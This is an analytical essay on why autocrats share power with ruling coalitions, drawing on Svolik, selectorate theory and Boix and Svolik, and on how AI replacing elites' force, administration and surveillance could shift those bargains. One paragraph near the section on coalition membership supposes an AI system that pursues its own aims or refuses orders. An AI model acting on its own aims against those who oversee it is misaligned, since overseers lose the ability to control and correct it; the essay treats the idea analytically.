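# Power-sharing between autocrats and their ruling coalitions when AI can replace elite cooperation

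## Why autocrats share power and what their allies supply

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a state whose citizens do not choose their policymakers in fair and reasonably competitive elections. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) classifies roughly 40 percent of the world's countries as autocracies. Autocrats share power by giving allies a share of offices, income or decisions in return for their support. They differ widely in how much they share and with whom, but very few have governed without sharing anything.

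Autocratic rule involves the ruler, his inner circle (or ruling coalition), and the population outside it. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik defines the ruling coalition as the people who support a dictator and, jointly with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival. He distinguishes the problem of authoritarian control, which is the conflict between those who rule and the majority they exclude, from the problem of authoritarian power-sharing, which is the conflict between the dictator and his own allies. The first problem leads to the second because a dictator rarely has enough resources to control the population by himself and so takes on allies.

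Some theorists leave the ruler's inner circle out of their models. The economist Mancur Olson, for example, modelled the ruler as a "stationary bandit" who personally holds a monopoly of coercive power and decides only how much to take. McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, objects that in any complex society the means of coercion are spread among many people. A ruler therefore holds his monopoly only indirectly, by controlling the people who control the weapons, and those people have their own priorities. A central question about AI is whether it could make Olson's simplification a fair description of a real regime.

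### What allies supply

The contributions of an inner circle fall roughly under five heads: force, administration, information, money and legitimacy.

Of the things allies supply, force is the one whose withdrawal can end a regime fastest. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a crowd in Bucharest that had turned against him. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force against the population. Ceaușescu was arrested within three days, then executed after a summary military trial. Soldiers who know they are indispensable can also demand payment, which is how Svolik explains the Egyptian military's complex of commercial enterprises. An armed force strong enough to protect a ruler may also be strong enough to remove him, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma.

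Administration means the people who carry out decisions in the provinces. China's central leadership depends on local officials whose conduct it cannot easily observe. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites research showing that the authorities often left citizens' complaints about local corruption uncensored on Weibo, the Chinese counterpart of Twitter, to monitor local officials' performance.

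The Stasi, East Germany's security service, is the standard example of allies supplying information. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, reports that it had almost 100,000 regular employees by 1989 and, on some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants, in a population of about 16 million. The article also repeats an estimate of one spy for every 66 citizens, which is only about 240,000 people, so the counts evidently differ over who was a spy. By any of these counts, the Stasi was exceptionally large for the country's population. The ratio was one to 5,090 in Saddam Hussein's Iraq and one to 10,000 in Chad under Hissène Habré.

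Autocrats get money from people who own or manage productive assets. When Hafez al-Asad of Syria prepared for his son Bashar, an ophthalmologist with no political career, to succeed him, he assembled old comrades-in-arms, officials of the ruling Baath Party and business elites. The business elites probably supplied capital and a working private economy, though Svolik does not list what each group contributed.

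Legitimacy is harder to define, but within a regime it amounts to other powerful people accepting one person, rather than any rival, as the one to obey. In Argentina in 1976, the commander of the armed forces seized the government, backed by a consensus of other high-ranking officers. Geddes and colleagues observe that military groups usually make their highest-ranked officer dictator because of strong chain-of-command norms. The lower ranks follow his orders because his fellow officers recognize him as leader.

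AI probably affects these five contributions very unequally. Software can take over listening and sorting without changing the work much, and it can also write propaganda. But only fellow officers can give a commander their recognition, and a ruler can do without it only if he can do without the officers. This is conjecture, though it follows fairly directly from what each contribution consists of.

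### How autocrats and autocracies fall

If allies matter this much, they should also be the main danger to rulers, and for most of the period since 1945 they were. Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least one day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish unambiguously how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and 20 were assassinated.

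The 68 percent figure is a share of irregular exits only. McGovern, working from the same data, notes that roughly two-thirds of all dictators in the period lost power by nonconstitutional means, so insiders removed somewhat less than half of the total. Svolik also uses the word "coup" for any forced removal by insiders, with or without soldiers, so his count includes both the colleagues who replaced Nikita Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964 and the officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966. Still, the typical dictator's position was precarious. The median leader in these data lasted three and a half years, and only about one in ten reached twenty.

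A leader can fall without his regime falling. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, distinguish three outcomes when an autocrat loses power: elected leaders take over, someone else from the incumbent group succeeds him and the regime continues, or a different group sets up a new autocracy. They define a regime as the basic rules, formal or informal, for choosing leaders and policies, so one regime can outlast many dictators, as in China under the Communist Party. If one general from a military council ousts another, they record only a change of leader. They count the change from Colonel Saye Zerbo's military dictatorship to Captain Thomas Sankara's in Burkina Faso as a change of regime, because Sankara's faction was rooted in different ethnic groups from Zerbo's. They use "coup" only for overthrows by members of the regime's own military.

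Coups therefore play a smaller role in counts of regimes, which also show a change around the turn of the century. Frantz and colleagues extended the regime data to 2017 and found that protests were overtaking coups as a cause of collapse. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, had already found a similar shift in how leaders lost power, using Svolik's data, which they updated to 2012.

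| What is counted | Period | Coups | Protests or revolts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders removed nonconstitutionally | 1946–2008 | 68% (any regime insiders) | 11% | Svolik |
| All leaders who lost office | 1960s and 1970s | almost 50% (military) | 4% (up to the end of the Cold War) | Kendall-Taylor and Frantz |
| All leaders who lost office | decade to 2012 | under 10% | 12% (since the end of the Cold War) | Kendall-Taylor and Frantz |
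| Regimes that collapsed | 1946–2000 | about a third of 198 | 16% | Frantz and colleagues |
| Regimes that collapsed | 2001–2017 | about 9% | 23% | Frantz and colleagues |

The figures do not fully support the conclusion that allies no longer matter much and that the masses are now the dictator's main problem. The recent period contains few cases. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues count 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, ten of them to protest, and nine percent of 44 is about four. They count another 19 that lost power through elections, but in their working paper they describe protests and elections as equally common. In both places they add that many of the elections came during or after mass protest. The fall in coups also has causes that have little to do with how much rulers depend on allies. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out that military regimes, where coups are the normal way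 of changing leaders, shrank from 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to less than 10 percent, and that Western governments began to suspend aid after coups against elected governments.

The categories in the data can also hide the role of allies. The same authors stress that a protest movement's success depends heavily on defections and disobedience among elites and security forces. The data count Romania in 1989 as a popular uprising, but it succeeded when the army stopped shooting. Many of the other falls attributed to protest may also have required some ally to withdraw support, and an automated security force would matter as much in those cases as in coups.

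### Why nobody enforces the promise

If a dictator promises his generals a say over promotions and then breaks his word, they have nobody to appeal to. Svolik names two conditions that distinguish authoritarian politics: no independent authority can enforce agreements among the dictator, his allies and his repressive agents, and violence is always available as the final way to settle disputes. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) contrasts this with democracies, where institutions such as independent high courts allow politicians to make binding commitments. A ruler without such institutions faces a commitment problem, because he cannot bind himself to keep a promise that he would later gain from breaking.

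In McGovern's account of Svolik's argument, a ruler who withholds income harms his allies for the moment, but they can still punish him. A ruler who takes away their power harms them now and also removes their means of enforcing any later bargain. The only effective deterrent is the allies' threat to replace him. Svolik calls an autocracy contested while that threat is credible and established once it no longer is. Geddes and colleagues argue that officers can credibly make this threat because weapons and men under orders are widely dispersed among them. The threat works only if the officers can also promise to support a dictator who consults them, which a factionalised officer corps cannot do.

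Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a group whose members cannot make binding commitments. As Gehlbach and colleagues present the model, each member *i* has a fixed amount of power γᵢ, and the members of the final coalition *X* divide a pie in proportion to power, so that each receives γᵢ / Σγⱼ, summed over the members of *X*. Any subgroup with more total power than the rest of the current coalition can eliminate the rest, but the survivors cannot commit to not eliminating one another later.

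In a coalition of two, the stronger member eliminates the weaker. A coalition of three is stable if no member outweighs the other two together. The two weakest could remove the strongest, but the weaker of them knows that she would be next. If four members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest outweighs any two of the others, so no two can safely form a coalition with him. The other three have 12 between them, enough to remove him, and would be stable without him, so they eliminate him. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest Lavrentii Beria as an example, whom the rest of the Soviet Politburo eliminated after Stalin's death. Adding a fifth member with a power of 20, who represents Stalin, makes the whole group stable. The other four have 22 between them, but to remove him they would need the member with 10, who can see that the other three would then eliminate him too.

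The model does not include AI, but a technology could add to the power of the strongest member in the group of four. If his power rises from 10 to 11, the others still eliminate him. If it rises above 12, he outweighs the other three combined, eliminates them and keeps the pie. The same happens if his power stays at 10 but he needs less of what the others supply, and their combined power drops below 10 as a result. On this reasoning, greater independence makes him no safer until his power exceeds the others' combined power, and then it makes him completely safe. Real coalitions are much murkier because nobody can put a number on anyone's power, so the example is best taken as an illustration of how coalitions work without an enforcer.

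### Two predictions, and three degrees of replacement

There are two competing predictions about how AI will change this bargain. The first is that if AI systems that answer to the leader can patrol, administer, monitor and advise, generals and ministers can no longer constrain him by threatening to withdraw their cooperation. The regime then moves toward personalist rule, in which one leader decides on appointments, policy and force without effective restraint from allies or a party. In selectorate theory, which starts from the number of supporters a ruler needs, this means that the number falls. The second prediction is that the people who can train, update, authorise, supply or switch off the systems gain the leverage that the old allies lose, so the ruler still depends on allies he cannot do without.

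Research on digital surveillance gives some reason to believe each prediction. Frantz and colleagues argue that a police state once required a regime to train, equip and keep the loyalty of thousands of cadres, which most dictatorships could not manage. A regime can now buy the technology and train a small group of officials to use it, so the ruler has to keep far fewer people loyal. But those officials are now hard to do without, and perhaps the vendor is too. Frantz and colleagues report that the Chinese firm Huawei had deployed surveillance technology in over a dozen authoritarian regimes. They studied the repression of citizens and did not test what happened to bargains among elites, so their statistics are not evidence for either prediction.

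AI could affect a ruler's allies in three ways, which are often confused. AI may merely assist them, as when a police chief's analysts search camera footage faster. The chief can still refuse an order, and his refusal may harm the ruler more than before. AI may also replace some allies but not others, for example informants but not the officers who command the tanks or the people who maintain the software. Only if AI replaces all of them does the ruler become Olson's bandit, with nobody left whose refusal could stop him. That would mean replacing even the people who run the data centres, supply the chips and repair the machines, because the ruler must satisfy anyone who can still bring the system down.

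Replacing an ally's labour weakens him only if the ruler gains control of the system that replaces it. An interior ministry that automates its files and keeps control of the system employs fewer clerks, but its minister can still refuse the ruler.

As of October 2026, no state has fully replaced elite cooperation with AI. Human officers still command the armies of every autocracy, and human officials run the ministries and treasuries. The clearest documented substitution is in surveillance and censorship, where Frantz and colleagues described software sifting text and images that human operators would otherwise have had to monitor. Even this work still involved people. Government monitors and technology and telecommunications companies jointly ran China's internet censorship, and imported surveillance tools needed trained officials to use them. Their account dates from March 2020, and AI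 systems have become far more capable since, so software can likely take over at least as much of this work as they described and may need less supervision.

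## How many allies a ruler needs and what they cost

A ruler's dependence on his allies has two parts, how many he needs and how easily he could replace them. Selectorate theory treats these as separate quantities and uses them to derive what he must pay to stay in office. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed the theory in a series of articles and a book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The prediction that AI will free rulers from their allies is about how many allies they need, but how easily they can replace them matters at least as much.

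### The coalition, the selectorate and two kinds of goods

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate (of size S) as the people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (of size W) is the smallest set of people whose support keeps the leader in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. In an autocracy, it is the people whose military rank or party membership allows them to aspire to install and remove leaders, and the winning coalition is often a small group of powerful individuals.

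S was larger in the Soviet Union than in Tsarist Russia. The tsars filled most senior posts from the nobility, while the Communists could promote almost anyone, including Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family and later led the country. Stalin's subordinates therefore knew that he could replace them from a very large pool.

Leaders reward supporters with public goods, which benefit everyone, and with private goods, such as state monopolies, kickbacks or access to hard-currency shops, which go only to people the leader picks. Most policies mix the two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates, who described how many African governments bought all crops at a fixed price below the world market price and then offered farmers cheap loans, fertiliser, seed and irrigation. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but a government could steer the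 subsidies to its supporters.

The size of the coalition determines whether a leader does better to reward his supporters with private goods or public goods. Suppose he has $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs ten supporters, he can instead give each of them $100 in private goods, which they prefer. If he needs 100, he can give each only $10, so they prefer the public good. The two are equally attractive when he needs 50.

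### How a challenger sets the price

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model politics as a game that repeats indefinitely. In each round the ruler has revenue R. He names a coalition, announces what he will spend on public and private goods, and keeps the rest. A challenger then names a coalition and makes a rival offer, and the members of the selectorate choose between the two. The ruler loses office only if fewer than W members of his coalition stay with him and at least W members of the challenger's coalition back the challenger.

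The challenger's best offer is to spend all of R in his first round. The ruler can pay his allies much less than that because they also care about later rounds. Each member of the selectorate has some personal affinity for each leader, perhaps from friendship or shared ideology. Everybody knows who is close to the ruler, but nobody knows who is close to the challenger until he has taken office. He then rebuilds his coalition from the people closest to him, and may well drop the person whose defection brought him to power.

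A potential defector therefore estimates his chance of keeping a place in the challenger's coalition at W/S. The challenger can offer him one large payment and then only that chance of further payments, while the ruler offers a smaller but certain payment in every round. The smaller W/S is, the less the challenger's offer is worth and the less the ruler has to pay. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this attachment to the incumbent the loyalty norm.

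This is the challenger's version of the commitment problem. The ruler's own promise holds in the model because his current allies are the people closest to him, so he has no reason to replace them. The model does not include a technology that would let him manage with fewer allies and so give him a reason to drop some.

A ruler therefore wants a small coalition and a large selectorate. Bueno De Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Failure and Political Survival*, use the theory to explain why autocrats create mass political systems. Universal suffrage with rigged elections suits an autocrat because almost anyone could in principle join the coalition, but very few people do. His allies also want a small coalition, up to a point, but they want a small selectorate too, because their bargaining power comes from being hard to replace.

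### What a smaller coalition costs

The effect of W and S on the ruler's bill is easiest to see in a case simpler than any that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues work out. Assume that the ruler hands out only private goods, that allies value them in proportion to the amount, and that affinities are too weak to affect the price. Let M be the total he spends each round, so that each ally receives M/W, and let d be the discount factor, the value an ally puts today on one unit of income in the next round. An ally who stays loyal can expect

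(M/W) / (1 − d).

An ally who defects gets his share of the challenger's whole revenue once, and afterwards has a W/S chance of the ordinary payment:

R/W + [d / (1 − d)] × (W/S) × (M/W).

The ruler pays just enough to make these equal, which gives

M = (1 − d)R / (1 − d × W/S).

The original model's equilibrium condition reduces to the same formula under these assumptions if W is at most about half of S. The table shows the results for d = 0.9.

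| Allies needed (W) | People who could fill the posts (S) | Defector's chance of being kept | Total bill, share of R | Payment to each ally, share of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 11.0% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 10.1% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 18.2% | 1.82% |
| 10 | 12 | 83% | 40.0% (all ten must stay) | 4.0% |

If AI does the work of 90 of the ruler's 100 allies and leaves the selectorate unchanged, his total payments to allies fall by less than one percent of revenue, and each remaining ally receives about nine times as much as before. The saving is small because a challenger also has fewer people to pay and can offer each of them ten times as much. When d is 0.9, the ruler must pay his allies at least ten percent of revenue, however few he has.

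Allies cost a ruler much more when they are hard to replace. Thousands of officers may be able to command a regiment, but perhaps only a dozen people understand a particular control system well enough to run it. If the ruler needs ten of those twelve, he pays 40 percent of his revenue for ten allies, when he previously paid 11 percent for 100. AI that shrinks the coalition therefore frees the ruler from dependence on his allies only if those who remain are easy to replace.

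The 40 percent figure assumes that the ruler must keep all ten allies, which the original model does not always require. In that model, when W is more than about half of S, the ruler can survive without a full coalition by preventing the challenger from assembling one. He needs to keep only three of the twelve, since the challenger can then recruit at most nine, and by the original condition this costs him about four percent of R. That makes sense if allies matter as votes on who should lead, but much less sense if the ten posts are jobs that somebody has to do for the regime to function, in which case the ruler must keep all ten and pay the 40 percent.

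Even this figure may be too low, because it assumes the challenger must recruit ten people. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues sketch a variant in which he needs no coalition of his own and only has to lure away enough of the ruler's. He could then offer his entire revenue to a single indispensable technician. By their formula, a ruler with twelve candidates for ten posts would have to spend at least three times his revenue to be safe, which he cannot do. With 1,000 candidates, he could hire about 100 people for the ten posts, as insurance, and pay about 12 percent of R. The price of indispensable people therefore depends heavily on whether their departure is enough to bring the ruler down or a rival must also build a working regime.

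AI could also make allies easier to replace. With good AI advice, a ruler's loyal cousin might be able to run a ministry without administrative experience. He and many people like him would then become possible ministers. AI could plausibly enlarge S, the pool of potential allies, for ministers and shrink it for engineers. Nobody has measured either effect in an autocracy.

Patient allies also cost less in this model, because the ruler's advantage lies in what he can promise for later rounds. Suppose each ally expects, in every round, a 30 percent chance that a machine will permanently take over his post, whoever is in power. His effective discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.63, and the cost of 100 allies out of 1,000 rises from 11 percent of revenue to about 39 percent. If this is right, a ruler who announces his automation plans in advance would have to pay considerably more for loyalty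 until he carries them out.

Greater wealth would not help the ruler much. If AI doubles the state's revenue, it also doubles what a challenger can offer, so the ruler still pays his supporters the same share. He keeps more in absolute terms, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that rulers can hold this surplus in reserve to compensate supporters in a crisis.

### Public goods when fewer supporters matter

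The theory predicts that as W falls, a ruler spends less overall and spends a larger share of it on private goods. Both changes hurt people outside the coalition, who receive only public goods. In the $1,000 example, a ruler who came to need only ten supporters instead of 100 would stop paying for the public good. The prediction assumes that W is at most about half of the selectorate. The effects reverse above that point, but few autocracies are likely to need a coalition that large.

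Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report broad support for this pattern across countries. They find that income, growth, investment, civil liberties, peace and several measures of health and education rise with their measure of coalition size and fall with their measure of selectorate size. Corruption is worse where the coalition is small and the selectorate large.

Some autocracies with small coalitions have nevertheless provided a good deal to the public. South Korea under military-backed rule, for example, had fast growth and widespread schooling. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) examines the theory using the East Asian developmental states as cases. A ruler may pay for schools because he needs skilled workers and taxable firms, even if teachers have no say in whether he stays in office.

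*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), argues that AI could remove this second motive. The paper starts from the mutual dependence between financial capital, human capital and labour. During the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, elites accepted public education, healthcare and wider political rights partly because they needed workers and feared unrest. If AI and humanoid robots can do the work, elites lose their material interest in the health and skills of the population. Public goods could then become club goods, which a small group produces for its own members. Carvalho's examples include private research into genetic engineering and anti-aging.

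He considers this future worse than feudalism. A feudal lord was bound by traditional obligations because he depended on a steward to manage the estate, a marshal to keep discipline, a clerk to keep the accounts and peasants to grow the food. A household with sufficiently capable machines would need none of these people.

Carvalho presents this as a speculative worst case and concedes that AI might instead produce abundance and unprecedented freedom. He writes mostly about elites as a class in democracies, so he does not explain what one ruler would have to pay the other members of that class. Still, his argument fills a gap in selectorate theory, which explains why a ruler with fewer essential supporters would neglect the public but not why the ruler could do so without losing revenue.

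Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues extend their model to taxation. Citizens decide how hard to work, so a high tax rate shrinks the economy, but a ruler with a small coalition accepts the loss because he needs to compensate so few people. If machines produced most of the revenue, he would lose little when citizens worked less. This last step is conjecture, but it relies only on the model and Carvalho's assumption about labour.

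### Criticisms of the theory

W and S are hard to identify in many autocracies. Gallagher and Hanson, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, question whether the two concepts are useful where formal institutions for changing leaders are absent or make no difference. A party constitution may give hundreds of people a vote on the next leader when only five of them will decide, and outsiders often learn who those five were only afterwards.

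The standard measure of W does not solve this problem. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built a five-point scale from Polity, a dataset that codes countries' political institutions. The scale combines regime type, the competitiveness and openness of executive selection, and the competitiveness of political participation. None of these components is a count of people, so an autocrat who cut his inner circle from 100 members to ten could easily keep the same score. The cross-country results are therefore much better evidence about large differences between political systems than about the change AI might bring within an autocracy.

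The scale also overlaps heavily with democracy, so it is hard to separate the effect of W from that of courts, elections or a free press. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical technique in the 2003 book introduces omitted variable bias, which arises when a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with one it includes. If democracy improves public health and democracies also score high on W, a regression that does not properly control for democracy will attribute some of democracy's effect to coalition size.

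Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had partly answered this objection in 2002. They deny that their theory merely renames familiar regime types. They argue that civil liberties, a free press and reliance on law are policies that result from a large coalition and selectorate, so counting them as part of democracy confuses effects with causes. They also say that W and S gave stronger and more consistent results than a conventional distinction between democracy and autocracy. This position is reasonable, but it does not correct a biased estimate. Clarke and Stone's objection does not affect the model's logic, but it weakens the evidence that coalition size has the predicted effects by itself.

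The most important objection for AI is that the basic model gives every member of the selectorate equal weight, ignoring differences in force and organisation. In a real regime, the general whose tanks surround the capital carries more weight than the minister of culture, and a faction that can act together carries more than the same number of isolated individuals. Later work by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith widens the range of threats that rulers face. *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* adds revolutions and coups to challenges within the existing system. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* examines when a ruler responds to revolutionaries by providing more public goods, and when he suppresses goods such as freedom of assembly that help them organise. These extensions answer the complaint that the theory ignores violence, but they do not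 weight individual allies by the force they command.

Elites can also have power that does not come from the ruler, such as an officer's standing among other officers. A new leader might need such a person whatever his affinities, in which case W/S greatly understates that person's chance of keeping a place. Replacing W/S with the actual chance, p, gives M = (1 − d)R / (1 − dp). At p = 0.1 the bill is again 11 percent of revenue. At p = 0.8 it is 36 percent, and if the allies are certain that any successor would keep them, the ruler must pay out all his revenue. Estimating p seems a better way to apply the theory to AI than trying to count a selectorate, because one can at least ask whether a new ruler would need the same people to run the same systems.

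### Whether an AI system can be a coalition member

If an AI system takes over the work of a secret police force whose director used to belong to the winning coalition, the system counts as equipment under selectorate theory's definitions, and it changes how many people the ruler needs. A coalition member compares the offers of the ruler and a challenger and can change sides. The system carries out the orders of whoever holds the authorisation codes and needs no private rewards, such as a monopoly on cement imports. The ruler has to pay for its chips, electricity and maintenance, just as he pays for ammunition, but this spending doesn't buy loyalty.

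As with the interior ministry that automates its files, W falls only if the ruler gains control of the system. If an engineer gains control instead, he replaces the director in the coalition and may be more useful to a challenger than the director was, because he can use the system without going through anyone else. The assumption that all supporters have equal weight fails most badly in this case, since a ruler could have ten supporters on paper, one of whom controls machines that do the work of the 90 people the ruler dismissed.

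A company that supplies the system could hold a seat in the same way. Carvalho expects that if advanced AI continues to require enormous capital and proprietary knowledge, a few firms will be able to coerce others by denying them access. If it becomes cheap to develop and run, those firms lose that power because customers can switch suppliers. In the cost formula, a ruler with one possible supplier is roughly like the ruler with twelve candidates for ten posts, and a ruler with many suppliers is closer to the one with 1,000 candidates.

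An AI system that pursued its own aims, or refused some orders, would be harder to classify. Like a coalition member, it could affect whether the ruler stayed in office, but neither the ruler nor a challenger could necessarily bribe it. The nearest equivalent in the model is a supporter whose affinity for a leader is so strong that payment makes no difference. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set that case aside because a leader with enough such supporters can survive without providing anything to anyone.

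## How allies hold a ruler to the bargain

Selectorate theory describes how much a ruler must give his allies to keep them loyal, and assumes that he will keep giving it. Svolik, first alone and then with the political scientist Carles Boix, modelled what allies can do if the ruler breaks his side of the bargain. In both models, they can punish him only by trying to remove him.

### Taking power in small steps

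*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who can exploit his position to gain power at his allies' expense. He might put a loyalist in charge of the presidential guard, or move part of the defence budget into his own office. He does this in small steps, and his allies see them only imperfectly. They try to deter him by threatening a coup.

Allies find it hard to use the threat of a coup because plotters can die, and one suspicious appointment is rarely worth that risk. If they wait for proof, the ruler may become too strong to remove, but if they act on suspicion, they will sometimes overthrow a ruler who has kept his word. Some of his attempts to gain power therefore go unpunished, and each one leaves the allies less able to punish the next. If he survives long enough, the regime changes from a contested autocracy to an established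 one, in which the threat of a coup no longer restrains him.

Luck matters a good deal, so two equally ambitious rulers can start from the same position and one can fall in his second year while the other rules for decades. Svolik uses the theory to explain why dictators' time in office varies so much and why power is far more concentrated in some dictatorships than in others.

A calculation much simpler than Svolik's model shows how AI might matter. Suppose a ruler needs five steps to become established and each carries a 20 percent risk of a successful coup. His chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Now suppose an AI system, perhaps one that controls the capital garrison's communications, gives him as much power as three of those steps. If installing it also carries a 20 percent risk, he needs only three steps in total, and his chance rises to 51 percent. If his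 allies understand what the system is for and the risk of installing it rises to about 49 percent, his chance is again about 33 percent.

On this reasoning, AI helps a ruler most when it looks like routine modernisation. Officers recognise the threat in a new presidential guard but may miss it in a new logistics platform. This is conjecture, and allies with competent technical advisers might well see the danger in time.

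Gradual change is also hard for outsiders to see. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that political authority becomes concentrated in individual leaders step by step, and that fixed regime labels hide this. A country could keep the same label in the data while its ruler took most of the steps toward personal rule.

### How much power a rival government needs

*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, by Boix and Svolik, models the balance of power explicitly. The ruler holds a share λ of the country's power. Many "notables" hold the rest, 1 − λ, and each has local influence but little national power. Governing requires a share κ, so the ruler recruits only enough notables as allies to make up the difference, μ = κ − λ.

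Take κ = 0.6. A ruler with λ = 0.2 needs allies who hold 0.4. The notables he leaves out hold the remaining 0.4, which is too little to govern, so a challenger who has all of them behind him still needs another 0.2 from the ruler's allies. In general the excluded notables hold 1 − κ, so the challenger must win over 2κ − 1, and the share of the ruler's allies who must defect is

ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ).

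| Ruler's share (λ) | Needed from allies (μ) | Share of allies who must defect (ρ*) | Position of the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% | Needs allies, and they can replace him |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 67% | Needs allies, and they can replace him |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 100% | The limit of what a rebellion can achieve |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | impossible | Needs allies, but no one can govern without him |
| above 0.6 | none | impossible | Needs nobody |

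The ruler becomes irreplaceable when his share of power, λ, reaches 1 − κ, before he stops needing allies at λ = κ. In this example, governing takes a share of κ = 0.6, so once the ruler holds more than 0.4, all the notables together hold too little to form a government without him. A ruler who starts at 0.2 and uses AI to take over half of what his allies supply reaches 0.4, the point at which they can no longer replace him, although he still needs them for the other half. The gap between these thresholds widens as governing takes more power. If κ were 0.75, the ruler would be irreplaceable at 0.25 and self-sufficient only at 0.75.

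Boix and Svolik analyze only rulers below the first threshold, so what happens between 0.4 and 0.6 is an inference from their set-up. Notables could still refuse to cooperate with a ruler in that range, but those who refuse must together hold more than 0.4 to keep him below 0.6. When the ruler holds 0.2, that is just over half of the notables' power. When he holds 0.5, it is more than 80 percent, and he needs to persuade only a few of them to cooperate. Even if enough notables refuse, the result is a country that nobody can govern, which is a much weaker threat than a new government with jobs to offer.

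These figures are illustrations. Boix and Svolik say the distribution of power inside a ruling coalition is extremely difficult to measure, and nobody could place a particular dictator at exactly 0.37. The order of the thresholds is more reliable. Whenever governing takes more than half of all power, a ruler who is gaining power becomes irreplaceable before he becomes self-sufficient.

### When an ally joins a rebellion

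Below the first threshold the allies can replace the ruler, but each must decide whether to take the risk without knowing what the others will do. Boix and Svolik treat this as a coordination game. An ally who supports the ruler receives a reward b if he stays in power. A challenger offers her something worth θ. If she joins the challenger and the rebellion fails, the ruler imposes a punishment r on her.

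| | Rebellion fails | Rebellion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ally supports the ruler | b | 0 |
| Ally joins the challenger | θ − r | θ |

Boix and Svolik explain that an ally receives θ even after a failed rebellion because she might prefer being second in command of the rebels in exile to serving the current ruler for very little.

If everyone knew θ exactly, the model would predict little. No one would join a rebellion for an offer worth less than zero, and everyone would join for an offer above b + r. For any offer in between, each ally would want to do whatever most of the others did, so whether a rebellion succeeded would depend only on what the allies expected of one another. Boix and Svolik think this is implausible when the stakes are so high.

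They therefore assume that allies hear about the offer in secret and through separate channels. Each ally receives a private signal of θ that is slightly wrong, and she joins if the signal is above some cutoff s*. An ally whose signal falls exactly on the cutoff must be indifferent between the two sides. If P is her estimate of the chance that the rebellion fails, supporting the ruler is worth P × b to her and joining is worth s* − P × r. These are equal when

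s* = P(b + r).

It remains to find P. The allies who will join are those with signals higher than hers, and she has no idea whether her own signal is among the highest or the lowest. Every share of joiners from zero to 100 percent is equally likely as far as she can tell. The rebellion fails if that share is no more than ρ*, so P = ρ*, and the cutoff is

s* = ρ*(b + r).

When b and r both equal 1, an ally of the ruler at λ = 0.2 joins only if she believes the offer is worth more than 1. This cutoff rises to 1.33 at λ = 0.3 and to almost 2 just below λ = 0.4. If the ruler stops paying, b drops to zero and each cutoff falls by half. This deters him from cheating, because cheating would make his allies easier to recruit.

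The formula adds rewards and punishments together, so a ruler can substitute one for the other. A well-paid general who expects only to be dismissed if a plot fails can be as loyal as a badly paid one who expects to be shot.

The model makes rebellion look easier than it often is because it assumes that an ally who stays loyal to a ruler who then falls gets nothing. This gives her a strong reason to join a rebellion she thinks will win. In practice, many officials survive a change of ruler by keeping quiet. If a loyal supporter could expect some reward k from the new ruler, the cutoff would become s* = ρ*(b + r) + (1 − ρ*)k. With k = 0.5 and a rebellion that needs half of the allies, it rises from 1 to 1.25. People whose skills any government needs, such as the engineers who run its AI systems, would be the most confident of keeping their posts. They would therefore have less reason than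 most to risk joining a rebellion, even though they could help it a great deal.

The model also treats the allies as identical except for the signals they receive. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that a lack of cohesion can leave regime members without influence over the dictator even where he shares power widely. In Boix and Svolik's terms, the army and the party might together hold far more than the 0.2 share of power a challenger needs, yet never join the same challenger. Their combined share is then a poor guide to the danger the dictator faces.

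### Whether a stronger ruler is harder to deter

As λ rises, a larger share of the allies must defect and each needs a better offer. The model does not imply that a stronger ruler is always more tempted to cheat, though, because he also has fewer allies to pay, so cheating saves him less.

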